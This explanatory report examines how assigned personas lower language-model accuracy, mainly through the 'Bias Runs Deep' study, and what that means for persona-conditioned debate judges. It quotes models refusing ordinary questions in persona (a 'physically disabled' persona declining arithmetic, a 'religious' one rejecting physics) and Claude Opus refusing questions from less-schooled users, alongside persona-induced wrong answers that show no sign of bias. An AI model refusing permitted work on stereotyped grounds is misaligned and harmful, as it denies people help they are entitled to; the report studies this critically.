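# How assigned personas weaken language model reasoning, and what this means for persona-conditioned judges

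## Persona prompts, reasoning tests and judges with an assigned viewpoint

A large language model generates text by continuing its prompt, so much of its behaviour depends on how the prompt is worded. One common way to steer a model is to give it a persona, an identity such as "an elementary-school tutor" or "a lifelong Republican" that the prompt tells it to adopt when it answers. Developers use personas for teaching tools and game characters, and social scientists use them to simulate the people they study. But some personas also make a model worse at problems whose answers don't depend on who is answering.

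In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) asked the June 2023 version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 whether an able-bodied or a physically disabled person is better at mathematics. It replied that disability has no bearing on mathematical ability. But when they told it to adopt the persona of a physically disabled person and gave it a mathematics question, it declined, citing the disability. With the persona of an able-bodied person, it answered the same question correctly. In another refusal it wrote, "as a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". Across 24 sets of test questions, the model scored on average a third lower with the disabled persona than with the able-bodied one.

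Those runs differed only in one sentence of the system prompt. Chat models take a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt holds directions for the whole conversation, such as the tone to take or the audience to write for, and ordinary users of a product often never see it. The user prompt holds the task at hand. The sentence that assigns a persona, called the persona instruction, usually goes in the system prompt. Gupta and colleagues tried ten wordings of this instruction and kept three that differed in style and passed a simple check, in which a model given a detailed persona had to correctly answer questions about that persona's stated attributes.

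One of the three instructions tells the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". A model that associates disability with being bad at arithmetic is, in a sense, following that instruction when it refuses to answer an arithmetic question as a disabled person. The fault lies in the association, and Gupta and colleagues see no justifiable reason for any of their personas to score lower on any of their tests. But a low score from a model told to mirror someone's abilities does not settle what would happen if it were told to share their values instead.

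### Whose identity the prompt describes

The word "persona" covers several things in this literature, and results about one of them often turn up as evidence about another.

Gupta and colleagues studied socio-demographic personas, which a social attribute defines: race, religion, gender, disability or political affiliation. An expert persona rests on knowledge of a field instead, as in "an expert in physics", and people assign it in the hope of better answers. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, ask what each kind of persona *should* do to a score, which is a more useful question than it may sound. Write M(p, T) for a model's performance on task T under persona p, and M(∅, T) for its performance with no persona. The advantage of the persona is then

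Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T).

This number should be zero or more for an expert in the right field, and exactly zero for an attribute with no bearing on the task. The irrelevant attributes they tested were first names and favourite colours, yet the worst of them lowered some models' performance by almost 30 percentage points. A person's religion is no more relevant to a chemistry question than a favourite colour is, so the number should be zero for religion too.

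User identity, meaning what the model learns about the person it is talking to, is separate from a persona assigned to the model. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. Some papers use the terms differently. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "persona" for attributes of the user.

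A persona assigned to the model is easy to confuse with a description of the user, because the two can lead to similar failures. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model of that year, refused almost 11% of questions from users with little schooling and poor English, compared with 3.6% when it saw no biography. In one refusal it called the terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". This closely resembles the refusal in the mathematics case, but here the model was making an assumption about the user rather than about the character it was playing.

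A user's stated identity can also change a model's answers without causing a refusal. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, varied by up to 3.8% depending on the user's stated identity. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations recovered the facts about equally well each time, so the identity seems to have affected the model's answers rather than its stored knowledge. This evidence applies only by analogy to judges with an assigned viewpoint, because they adopt a persona themselves rather than respond to a user's identity.

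### Scoring an answer

To measure how much a persona weakens a model's reasoning, researchers need questions with known answers. The usual source is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from college chemistry to world history. Gupta and colleagues took 22 of their 24 question sets from MMLU and added one on sports and one on short programming tasks. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its accuracy was the share of questions it got right.

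A refusal lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does. This is defensible, since a refusal doesn't help the person who asked, but it combines two behaviours in one number. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted correct answers, incorrect answers and refusals separately. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used open-ended mathematics problems, for which a script extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with the key, so the model can't score by guessing among four letters.

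Accuracy under a persona means little without a no-persona baseline, which is the same model's accuracy on the same questions with no persona instruction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance and found that some had no such baseline. Gupta and colleagues ran one and also tested the persona "a human", which scored so close to the baseline that they treated the two as equivalent. Because the model's answers varied somewhat even on its most deterministic setting, they averaged nine runs for every persona and question set, three for each wording of the instruction.

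There are two ways to report a loss. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly with no persona and 90 with one. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 45%. The absolute drop is 15 percentage points. The relative drop is the loss as a share of the baseline:

relative drop = (60 − 45) / 60 = 25%.

A fall from 30% to 15% is also 15 percentage points, but the relative drop is 50%. Gupta and colleagues' headline figures are relative drops, while the "almost 30" from Luz de Araujo and colleagues is in percentage points, so the two are comparable only after one is converted.

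Blind guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions. If a model that starts at 60% loses all its ability but still picks a letter every time, its score falls by about 58% in relative terms. Lost ability alone can't explain a much larger drop, so the model must be refusing to answer or systematically choosing wrong answers.

### Why anyone would want a judge with a viewpoint

Many developers now use language models as judges to grade or compare texts in place of human raters, who are slower and cost more. A persona-conditioned judge is a language model told to decide between arguments as a person with a given identity or viewpoint. The survey by Tseng and colleagues lists earlier evaluators that play the general public, a critic or a news author.

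The case for a judge with an assigned viewpoint comes from moral and policy questions, which have no answer key. On a chemistry question, such a judge would be pointless. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. With no correct answers to compare against, they could not measure the judge's accuracy. They gave the judge no persona and told it to stay objective, so that no assigned belief would bias the outcome.

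That was reasonable for studying the debaters, but a judge without a persona is still not neutral. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and compared the ratings with those of human annotators whose race, gender, age and education were on record. With no demographic information in the prompt, every instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow requests, as chat models are) matched White annotators' ratings more closely than Black or Asian annotators', and college-educated annotators' ratings more closely than those of less educated annotators. Anyone who uses such a model as a neutral rater is therefore unknowingly favoring the judgments of White and college-educated people.

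A judge's leaning is also hard to see in its verdict. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the term "normative smuggling" for cases where a model applies a rubric to a borderline case and decides by its own values, but the result appears to follow from the rubric. More thought would not resolve all the disagreements settled this way. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) predicts that people and cultures will still disagree about which actions are good even after ideal reflection. Using several judges with declared viewpoints would at least make the disagreement visible.

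Personas do change verdicts. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave models personas built from six attributes and set them moral dilemmas, and found that political ideology and personality shifted the models' stances most. But a persona can change a judge's verdicts without bringing them closer to the views of the group it is supposed to represent. This report uses "viewpoint fidelity" to mean how closely the model's values and opinions match those of the group.

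Average ratings can hide differences between groups. In one example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated the same comment for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Both groups had the same mean, but the men's ratings clustered in the middle while the women's split towards the ends. The researchers therefore compare whole distributions using the earth mover's distance, which is the share of ratings that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps each must move. They rescale this distance into a similarity score from 0 to 1.

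On that measure, telling an instruction-tuned model to rate as a White annotator brought it slightly closer to White annotators. Telling it to rate as a Black annotator moved it *further* from Black annotators than giving it no profile, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Black annotators did find the comments more offensive than the average annotator did, but the profile exaggerated this, raising the model's ratings by about 1.5 times the real difference. This is a problem for persona-conditioned judges, because personas would be most useful for groups that the default judge represents badly.

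### Debate and consultancy

The judging task here comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in short turns and a judge decides who wins. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

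Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge may question the system but hears no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a deliberate worst case of relying on one expert who may mislead. Their human judges, answering questions about stories they had not read, were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies. Some of that gap may come from the design. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak.

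The effect of debate also depends on who judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41% to 58%. Among AI judges with no assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

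### Values and competence

The mathematics refusal suggests that a prompt can't be relied on to change a judge's values without also changing its competence, meaning its ability to tell a good argument from a bad one. But in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), where AI judges assessed claims about COVID-19 after a debate, judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those without.

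Part of the difficulty is that researchers can check how faithfully a judge represents a group's views on moral questions, but not whether its answers are accurate. They can check accuracy on factual questions, but a difference in values should not change those answers. Any claim that a persona leaves a judge's competence intact on moral questions therefore has to rely on evidence from other kinds of questions.

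Values and competence may not be fully separable. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that values are entangled with a large number of facts about the world. Irving and colleagues worried early on about belief bias in human judges, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. Assigning a persona deliberately gives a model judge a set of prior beliefs. The judge could adopt the bias along with the beliefs, and its verdicts would still look like those of someone with a different outlook.

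A modest loss of reasoning ability could matter a good deal in a debate judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that extends what a strong judge can do and magnifies a weak judge's faults, perhaps with a threshold of ability between the two. The paper presents this threshold only as an intuition. If it is right, a judge just above the threshold without a persona could fall below it with one, and the debaters would then do best by appealing to its prejudices.

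## How much accuracy fell in the first large study

The risk of giving a judge a persona depends on how much the persona reduces its ability. The first large attempt to measure this reduction was *Bias Runs Deep*, which Gupta and colleagues posted in November 2023 and published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. All four of its models date from 2023 and are far weaker than the ones people use now. The study is still worth examining in detail, partly because some of its headline figures are much better supported than others.

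### Personas, questions and baselines

The study covers 19 socio-demographic personas in five groups and 24 datasets of 99 to 257 questions each, for a total of 4,199 questions. Five of the MMLU subjects originally had more than 257 questions, and Gupta and colleagues cut each of them to a random 250 because they had limited resources.

All three persona instructions assign the model a persona and require it to stay faithful to that persona. One is the "closely mirror" sentence quoted earlier, another requires answers in "strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and the third requires answers "true to the characteristics and attributes of this role". The researchers tried ten wordings, including just "You are" followed by the persona, but that one was not among the three they kept. A developer who writes only "You are a religious person" might therefore see a smaller effect.

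The baselines partly address the worry that the insistent wording of the instructions caused the loss. Gupta and colleagues put "Human" and "Average Human" in place of the persona in the same three instructions. "Human" scored about the same as no persona, so the wording doesn't lower accuracy by itself, and the loss must come from the social attribute or from the attribute and the wording together. "Average Human" is a lower baseline that shows how well the model does when it imitates an ordinary person, so a persona that scores below it reduces accuracy by more than that imitation does.

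Each reported accuracy comes from nine runs at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word. The study tested differences for statistical significance at the usual 5% level using the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values around a score.

### Losses by persona

With the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, all of the 19 personas except the man, the woman and the Caucasian person scored below "Human" over the whole set of questions. The physically disabled and religious personas did worst, each with an average relative drop of more than 35%. Some personas also scored below "Average Human", and Gupta and colleagues give the physically disabled person and the Trump supporter as examples in an earlier version of the paper.

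The table gives the number of datasets, out of 24, on which each persona scored significantly below "Human".

| Group | Datasets with a significant drop |
|---|---|
| Disability | physically disabled 23, able-bodied 2 |
| Religion | religious 21, atheist 20, Christian 17, Jewish 8 |
| Political affiliation | Trump supporter 12, lifelong Republican 8, lifelong Democrat 5, Obama supporter 2 |
| Race | African 4, Hispanic 2, Asian 1, Caucasian 0 |
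| Gender | non-binary 3, transgender woman 1, transgender man 1, man 0, woman 0 |

These add up to 130 significant drops out of a possible 456, and five personas (physically disabled, religious, atheist, Christian and Trump supporter) account for 93 of them. The abstract's claim that 80% of the personas show bias is correct, because the paper counts a persona as showing bias if accuracy drops on at least one dataset. But the claim makes the drops sound more evenly spread across personas than they are in the table.

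Gupta and colleagues also compared personas within each group, because two religious personas are more alike than a religious persona and "Human". The able-bodied and physically disabled personas differed significantly on 23 of the 24 datasets. Among the religious personas, Jewish and religious differed most, on 19 datasets. The political pair that differed most did so on nine datasets, and the tallies for race and gender were three each. The earlier version of the study had only a man and a woman in the gender group and found no significant difference between them, so the three gender differences appeared only after the transgender and non-binary personas were added.

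The atheist persona shows why personas need to be compared both with each other and with "Human". It scored much higher than the religious persona in physics and chemistry, but significantly below "Human" on 20 datasets, nearly as many as the religious persona did. The model therefore doesn't simply associate atheists with being good at science. Mentioning religion at all seems to have lowered accuracy, and some religious identities lowered it more than others.

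The largest drops in accuracy relative to "Human" were 69%, for the religious persona on college chemistry, and 64%, for the physically disabled persona on high school world history. A 69% drop takes any starting score below about 80% to under the level of random guessing, so the model must often have declined to answer the chemistry questions or favored wrong options. The religious persona's accuracy fell by only 11% on high school world history, a drop that was not statistically significant.

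### Differences by field

Gupta and colleagues grouped all the datasets except the sports one into five fields and compared five pairs of personas in each field. The numbers below show the relative drop in accuracy, in per cent, from the first persona in each pair to the second. A dash marks a difference that was not significant.

| Pair | Natural science | Formal science | Computer science | Social science | Ethics |
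|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied, physically disabled | 35 | 48 | 33 | 33 | 23 |
| Atheist, religious | 33 | – | 45 | 10 | – |
| Jewish, Christian | 8 | 18 | 13 | – | – |
| Obama supporter, Trump supporter | 11 | – | 31 | 7 | 27 |
| Lifelong Democrat, lifelong Republican | – | – | 8 | 5 | – |
| *Questions in the field* | 1,293 | 198 | 566 | 1,642 | 250 |

Gupta and colleagues read these gaps as consistent with common stereotypes, and some clearly are. The religious persona does badly in physics, and the Jewish persona beats the Christian one in all three scientific fields. Other results fit less well. If the model were reproducing the stereotype that religious people distrust science, computer science would be an odd place for the widest gap. The physically disabled persona fell furthest behind the able-bodied one on high school world history, with a drop of 62.5%, yet there is no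 familiar stereotype about disability and history. Gupta and colleagues remark on this result and suggest that dividing the social sciences more finely would reveal more patterns.

The ethics column matters most for anyone who wants a judge of moral arguments. Its scores come from a single dataset of 250 questions, called moral scenarios. The Trump supporter persona scored 27% below the Obama supporter on it. That gap may reflect different moral views rather than a loss of ability, and the two can't be separated using this dataset. But the physically disabled persona also scored 23% below the able-bodied one on the same questions, and it is hard to see what difference in values could explain that. At least some of the loss on moral questions therefore looks like a loss of ability, as it does on mathematics.

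The dashes don't necessarily mean equal accuracy. Gupta and colleagues describe the religious and atheist personas as "on par" in the formal sciences, and say the model treats the various religious personas as equally adept in ethics. But those fields had only 198 and 250 questions, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

### What a small dataset can show

A score on 99 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all similar questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for adding error bars to evaluations, warns that when a model samples its answers at random, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

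The Wilson interval gives a range for the true accuracy. *CogniLoad* (2025), a paper on a reasoning benchmark, writes out the formula. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, the two ends of the interval are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( (p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If someone repeated the experiment many times with fresh questions, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true accuracy.

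Five of the 24 datasets, including college chemistry, have 99 questions. For a model that scores 60% on one of these, z²/2n is 0.019, the term after the ± sign is 0.098 and the denominator is 1.039. The interval runs from (0.619 − 0.098)/1.039 to (0.619 + 0.098)/1.039, or from about 50% to 69%. For the same score on 250 questions, it runs from about 54% to 66%.

Wilson's formula was a good choice for datasets of this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The textbook 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, was too narrow. With 100 questions, it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval contained it about 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also argue that the parts of a large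 benchmark should be analyzed separately, because questions from different subjects are not draws from one pool. The precision gained from 4,199 questions therefore does not carry over to a claim about college chemistry.

In the earlier example, accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, a relative drop of 25%. With 99 questions, the intervals around the two scores are about 50% to 69% and 36% to 55%, which overlap. With 250 questions, the intervals are 54% to 66% and 39% to 51%, which do not overlap.

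Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because both personas answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference in score on each question, then averaging those differences. A hard question tends to be hard under either persona, so subtracting the scores removes the variation in difficulty that they share. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 10 percentage points on either side of the 15-point drop for 99 questions. The loss is then clearly real, but the relative drop could be anywhere from about 9% to 41%.

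The very large drops are still clear evidence that something went badly wrong, because chance does not produce a 69% fall on 99 questions. Their exact size is less certain, since the largest of 24 noisy numbers is usually one that chance has inflated. The ranking of datasets is even less certain. The religious persona's three largest losses against the atheist one were 56.4% in college physics (101 questions), 55.8% in high school chemistry (202) and 52.8% in machine learning (111), and these are too few questions to tell which loss was really the largest.

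Gupta and colleagues averaged nine runs but don't say whether n in their formula is the number of questions or the number of answers. Counting all 891 answers to 99 questions would shrink the interval around 60% to about 57% to 63%. That would be much too narrow because, as Miller points out, nine answers to one question are not independent. In his worked example, the model samples its answers at random, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Even then, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. At temperature 0, the repeated answers mostly agree, so they add very little information.

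Temperature 0 can also distort the measured effect of a persona. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a persona lowers the probability of the right answer to some question from 55% to 45%. A model that answers in one step at temperature 0 would go from always right to always wrong. If the persona instead lowers the probability from 95% to 55%, the score does not change. GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning first, so its scores did not follow the probabilities this exactly, but the drops could still overstate the shift in the model's tendencies on some questions and miss it on others.

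### When to count a persona as biased

Noise matters most for the rule that a persona shows bias if it drops on at least one of 24 datasets. Imagine a persona with no effect at all. At the 5% level, each dataset has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop by luck, and another 2.5% of showing a significant gain. If the datasets are independent, the chance of at least one false drop is

1 − 0.975²⁴ ≈ 45%.

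With 19 such harmless personas, one would expect eight or nine to count as biased.

The real false-alarm rate may be quite different from this. If Gupta and colleagues called a drop significant only when two Wilson intervals failed to overlap, false drops would be much rarer, with a chance of roughly 6% across the 24 datasets. If they counted repeated runs as separate questions, false drops would be more common. Their description of the test is too brief to show how they ran it. All the personas also share one "Human" baseline, so if the "Human" score on some dataset were unusually high by chance, several personas would look worse at once.

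Of the 16 personas that count as biased, three have a significant drop on exactly one dataset (Asian, transgender man and transgender woman) and three on two (able-bodied, Hispanic and Obama supporter). On the 2.5% assumption, a persona with no real effect would show two or more such drops by chance about 12% of the time, and three or more about 2% of the time. A safer count is therefore the ten of 19 personas with drops on at least three datasets. There is some evidence that the other six also reduce accuracy, since they all scored below "Human" over the full 4,199 questions, where the margin of error is only about 1.5 percentage points even if n counts each question once. For these six, a small loss spread over many subjects is more believable than a bias in one subject.

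Adjustments of this kind don't change the results for the physically disabled, religious, atheist and Christian personas. Each had at least 17 significant drops out of 24, too many to be due to chance.

### How much the wording matters

An application uses only one instruction, so its drop in accuracy can differ from an average over three. Gupta and colleagues found that one of their three wordings lowered accuracy considerably more than the average. With that wording, the physically disabled persona's average drop was 53%, compared with 40% across all three. On the programming dataset, the Trump supporter's drop relative to the Obama supporter was 72%, compared with 49%. They don't identify which wording it was.

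Some figures from another part of the study add to this. When Gupta and colleagues later tested prompts meant to remove the bias, they used only the "take the role" wording, and they reported the drops with no such correction for comparison. Set beside the three-wording averages, these show how unevenly the wording acts:

| Pair and dataset | Average of three wordings | "Take the role" only |
|---|---|---|
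| Able-bodied, physically disabled: high school world history | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| Able-bodied, physically disabled: college mathematics | 53.3% | 37.5% |
| Able-bodied, physically disabled: college physics | 48.5% | 26.1% |
| Atheist, religious: college physics | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| Atheist, religious: high school chemistry | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| Atheist, religious: machine learning | 52.8% | 53.7% |

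The choice of wording made almost no difference for the religious persona, but for the physically disabled persona it nearly halved the drop in physics accuracy and increased the drop in history. With a hundred questions, noise could explain some of this, but probably not a 22-point gap that appears in one pair and not the other. A harmless-looking change to a persona instruction can therefore change how much accuracy falls for one group but not another, and testing the new wording on a single persona would not reveal that difference.

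### Three other models

Gupta and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment on three other models: the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's stronger GPT-4-Turbo, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-70B-Chat, which they compressed to fit on their hardware. They used 12 of the personas and all 24 datasets, but only the "adopt the identity" wording and a single run. The last five columns of the table show the number of datasets on which accuracy differed significantly between two personas in the same group, for the pair that differed on the most datasets.

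| Model | Personas that differ from "Human" overall | Disability | Religion | Politics | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June) | 16 of 19 | 23 | 19 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 (November) | 12 of 12 | 23 | 23 | 4 | 23 | 23 |
| Llama-2-70B | 10 of 12 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 5 of 12 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The November version of GPT-3.5 did worse than the June version. All 12 personas scored significantly below "Human", and race and gender, which had made little difference in June, now produced gaps on 23 datasets. Gupta and colleagues also write that some personas, such as the Caucasian one, can do better than "Human", which is consistent with all 12 scoring below it only if they mean on individual datasets. Some of the relative changes between paired personas are so extreme that they are hard to interpret. They range from a 100% drop, where the second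 persona got nothing right, to a 300% gain, where it scored four times as high as the first. A gain that large usually means the first score was close to zero, so the persona with the supposed advantage must have been failing on some datasets too.

It is unclear how much of the change from June to November is due to the model. The June figures average three prompt wordings, while the November figures come from only one, "adopt the identity". If that wording lowered accuracy most in June, part of the deterioration comes from the prompt. Comparing the two model versions on that wording alone would settle the question, but Gupta and colleagues don't report that comparison.

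The pattern in Llama-2 is nearly the reverse of that in GPT-3.5. Disability was the worst group for GPT-3.5 in June, but in Llama-2 its two personas differed in accuracy on only three datasets, while the two race personas differed on 17. Of the 12 personas, only the atheist and the Obama supporter did as well as "Human". This is a good reason to doubt that a list of risky personas for one model applies to another. A designer who used the GPT-3.5 results to rule out disability and religion personas and accept race and gender ones would have been wrong about Llama-2.

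GPT-4-Turbo did best. Five personas differed significantly from "Human" overall: the physically disabled person, the atheist, the religious person and the two political supporters. Gupta and colleagues describe the differences as minimal. With 4,199 questions and an accuracy of around 80%, a gap of roughly two percentage points is significant, so the abstract's figure of 42% of personas showing bias in this model is a poor guide to how much accuracy they lose. That figure also counts overall differences, while the 80% for GPT-3.5 counts personas with a drop on at least one dataset. Some gaps on individual datasets were larger. On some, the Trump supporter scored 15% below the Obama supporter, and the religious persona ranged from 10% above the Jewish one to 20% below it.

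Among four models from one year, the share of personas that lowered accuracy ranged from under half to all, and the strongest model lost the least accuracy. Results from later models are needed to tell whether that trend continued.

### Personas with two attributes

A judge meant to represent a real person would normally have several social attributes. Gupta and colleagues built 13 compound personas, such as "an Asian Trump supporter", and tested them on the June version of GPT-3.5.

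Personas that combined an attribute that lowered accuracy a lot with one that lowered it little scored between the two. For example, the "physically disabled man" persona scored higher than "physically disabled person" and lower than "man", and every other mixture of this kind followed the same pattern. The physically disabled persona in the main experiment had no stated gender. Adding "man" raised its score, even though "man" had no measurable effect by itself and might have been expected to change nothing.

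Some personas that combined two attributes, each of which lowered accuracy, scored higher than personas with either attribute alone. This was true of the physically disabled religious person, the atheist Trump supporter and the physically disabled Trump supporter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that on many questions only one of the two attributes triggers a biased response, and the other suppresses it. The compound persona would then answer incorrectly mainly on questions that both single-attribute personas get wrong. They offer this as a guess, and it doesn't explain the religious Trump supporter, which scored above the religious persona but below the Trump supporter.

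## Refusals to answer and errors that give no sign of bias

A persona can lower a model's score by making it refuse more questions or answer more of them wrongly, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Anyone who runs a persona-conditioned judge needs to distinguish the two, because a wrong answer with ordinary-looking reasoning is hard to notice, unlike a refusal.

Let r be the abstention rate, the share of questions the model declines to answer, and let a be its accuracy on the questions it does answer. Its overall accuracy is then

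A = (1 − r) × a.

Gupta and colleagues report s, the share of errors that are abstentions, rather than r. Errors make up 1 − A of all responses, so r = s × (1 − A).

With the physically disabled persona, abstentions made up 58% of GPT-3.5's errors. If we combine that figure with the invented 45% accuracy from the earlier example, the model gets 55 of 100 questions wrong, and about 32 of those errors are abstentions, so r is about 0.32. It answers the other 68 questions and gets 45 right, so a is about 0.66.

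In that example, the model's 66% on the answered questions may exceed its 60% with no persona only because it declined the harder questions. How much of the 15-point loss comes from abstention depends on how well the model would have done on the 32 declined questions with no persona, which can't be calculated from r and a.

| No-persona accuracy on the 32 declined questions | Points lost to abstentions | Points lost to wrong answers |
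|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 8 | 7 |
| 47% | 15 | 0 |
| 60% | 19 | −4 |

In the last row, the persona would have slightly improved the model's other answers. The 58% is abstention's share of all errors, including those the model would have made without the persona. All three rows fit that figure, so we can't infer from it how much of the *loss* comes from abstention.

Abstentions made up 49% of the errors for the religious persona and 35% for the atheist, but less than 11% for the personas defined by race, gender or politics. At 45% accuracy, 11% of errors would be about six questions in 100, so abstentions could explain at most 6 points of a 15-point loss. The Trump supporter persona scored significantly below "Human" on 12 datasets, so unless its overall loss was very small, wrong answers must account for most of it. A developer who tested that persona by looking for refusals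 would have found few and might have concluded that it was safe.

### What the refusals assume

Gupta and colleagues noticed the abstentions while reading the model's responses. Many abstentions include a reason, and the reasons vary more than the word "stereotype" suggests.

On a multiple-choice law question that required no physical act, the model with the physically disabled persona said it was "unable to physically perform tasks such as conducting legal research". On a question about the sociologist Émile Durkheim, it said it could not "access or read the text", although the question was already in its prompt. Both responses assume that a physical disability prevents reading and thinking. This might help explain why the persona did so badly in world history, where many questions come with a passage to read.

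The religious persona produced two kinds of excuse for not answering. On a physics question, the model claimed ignorance, saying that its beliefs centred on faith and that it did "not possess the expertise or knowledge in the field of physics". On a question about measurement, it objected on principle, rejecting the whole idea of scientific uncertainty and saying that an answer would go "against my religious beliefs". Few religious people would recognise that objection as theirs. A refusal on principle is more troubling in a judge than a claim of ignorance, because it could be mistaken for an accurate representation of a viewpoint.

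With the atheist persona, the model declined to answer a question on poverty, on the grounds that it did not believe in "any absolute poverty line drawn by any higher power or divine authority". An absolute poverty line is a fixed income threshold and has nothing to do with religion. The response contains no claim about atheists' abilities. The persona seems to have changed how the model interpreted the word "absolute". If so, a persona can make an answer worse without any assumption about the group's ability. This may partly explain why accuracy fell on so many datasets with the atheist persona.

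### Comparing questions that both personas answered

To look for errors beyond the abstentions, Gupta and colleagues compared the accuracy of two personas at a time, using only the questions that the model answered under both. The gap between the able-bodied and physically disabled personas shrank, as expected when abstentions are common, but large gaps remained for several pairs. In college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona scored 39% below the Obama supporter persona.

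This comparison removes abstentions from both scores and uses the same questions for both personas, so neither faces harder ones and any gap must come from their answers. It is much better than comparing the two values of a, which may come from different sets of questions.

The 39% is weak evidence on its own. Gupta and colleagues used a single run with one persona instruction for this test, because the set of answered questions changes from run to run. The college mathematics dataset has only 99 questions to begin with. Suppose the Obama supporter got 33 of them right and the Trump supporter 20, a relative drop of 39%. The Wilson intervals would overlap, at about 25% to 43% and 13% to 29%. Gupta and colleagues don't report a question-by-question comparison, which would be more sensitive.

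The paper's averages also suggest that 39% is too high. Over all nine runs, with abstentions counted as errors, the average gap for this pair in college mathematics was at most 16.9%, because that was the fifth largest gap and college mathematics was not among the top five datasets. Removing a small number of abstentions should not more than double the gap, so the particular wording or chance probably contributed a good deal to the 39% figure. The nine-run gaps on the programming and ethics datasets are better evidence that the Trump supporter persona does worse, although those averages include any abstentions.

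Restricting the test to the shared set can also bias the result. If the model abstains on the questions where it most strongly associates the persona with incompetence, the test discards those questions, and the remaining gap understates how much the persona would harm the model's reasoning if it had to answer. The restriction has little effect on the results for the political personas, which rarely abstained, but it could remove roughly a third of the questions for the physically disabled persona.

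The test also doesn't cover what the responses say. A hidden error here means a wrong answer that was caused by the persona but shows no sign of this in its text. Some wrong answers in the shared set may openly mention the persona before picking an option, and a careful reader would catch those. Others may be format failures, since a script extracted each answer from the model's final sentence and could have missed one phrased unusually. Gupta and colleagues describe the remaining bias as not readily apparent in the responses, but they don't count how many wrong answers looked normal.

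A reader can't tell from a single response whether a persona caused an error. GPT-3.5 made many mistakes in college mathematics without a persona, and an algebra error looks the same whatever caused it. To detect the effect, someone has to run the same questions with and without the persona and compare the error totals. A debate judge with a persona usually gives one verdict on one debate, so its user has nothing to compare it with.

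### Talking about a group and playing a member of it

GPT-3.5's refusals when assigned the persona of a disabled person contradicted its answers to direct questions about disability. Later studies have found similar gaps between models' statements about groups and the models' behavior in other tasks.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) is the closest parallel. The researchers had six models write 100 personas for each group, defined by gender, race or political ideology, and then make a decision as each persona, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood. They also told the same models that someone had evacuated and asked which group that person most likely belonged to. The more advanced models showed less bias on the direct question but larger differences between groups when they played the personas. These differences were mostly in the same direction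 as those in studies of real people, but much larger.

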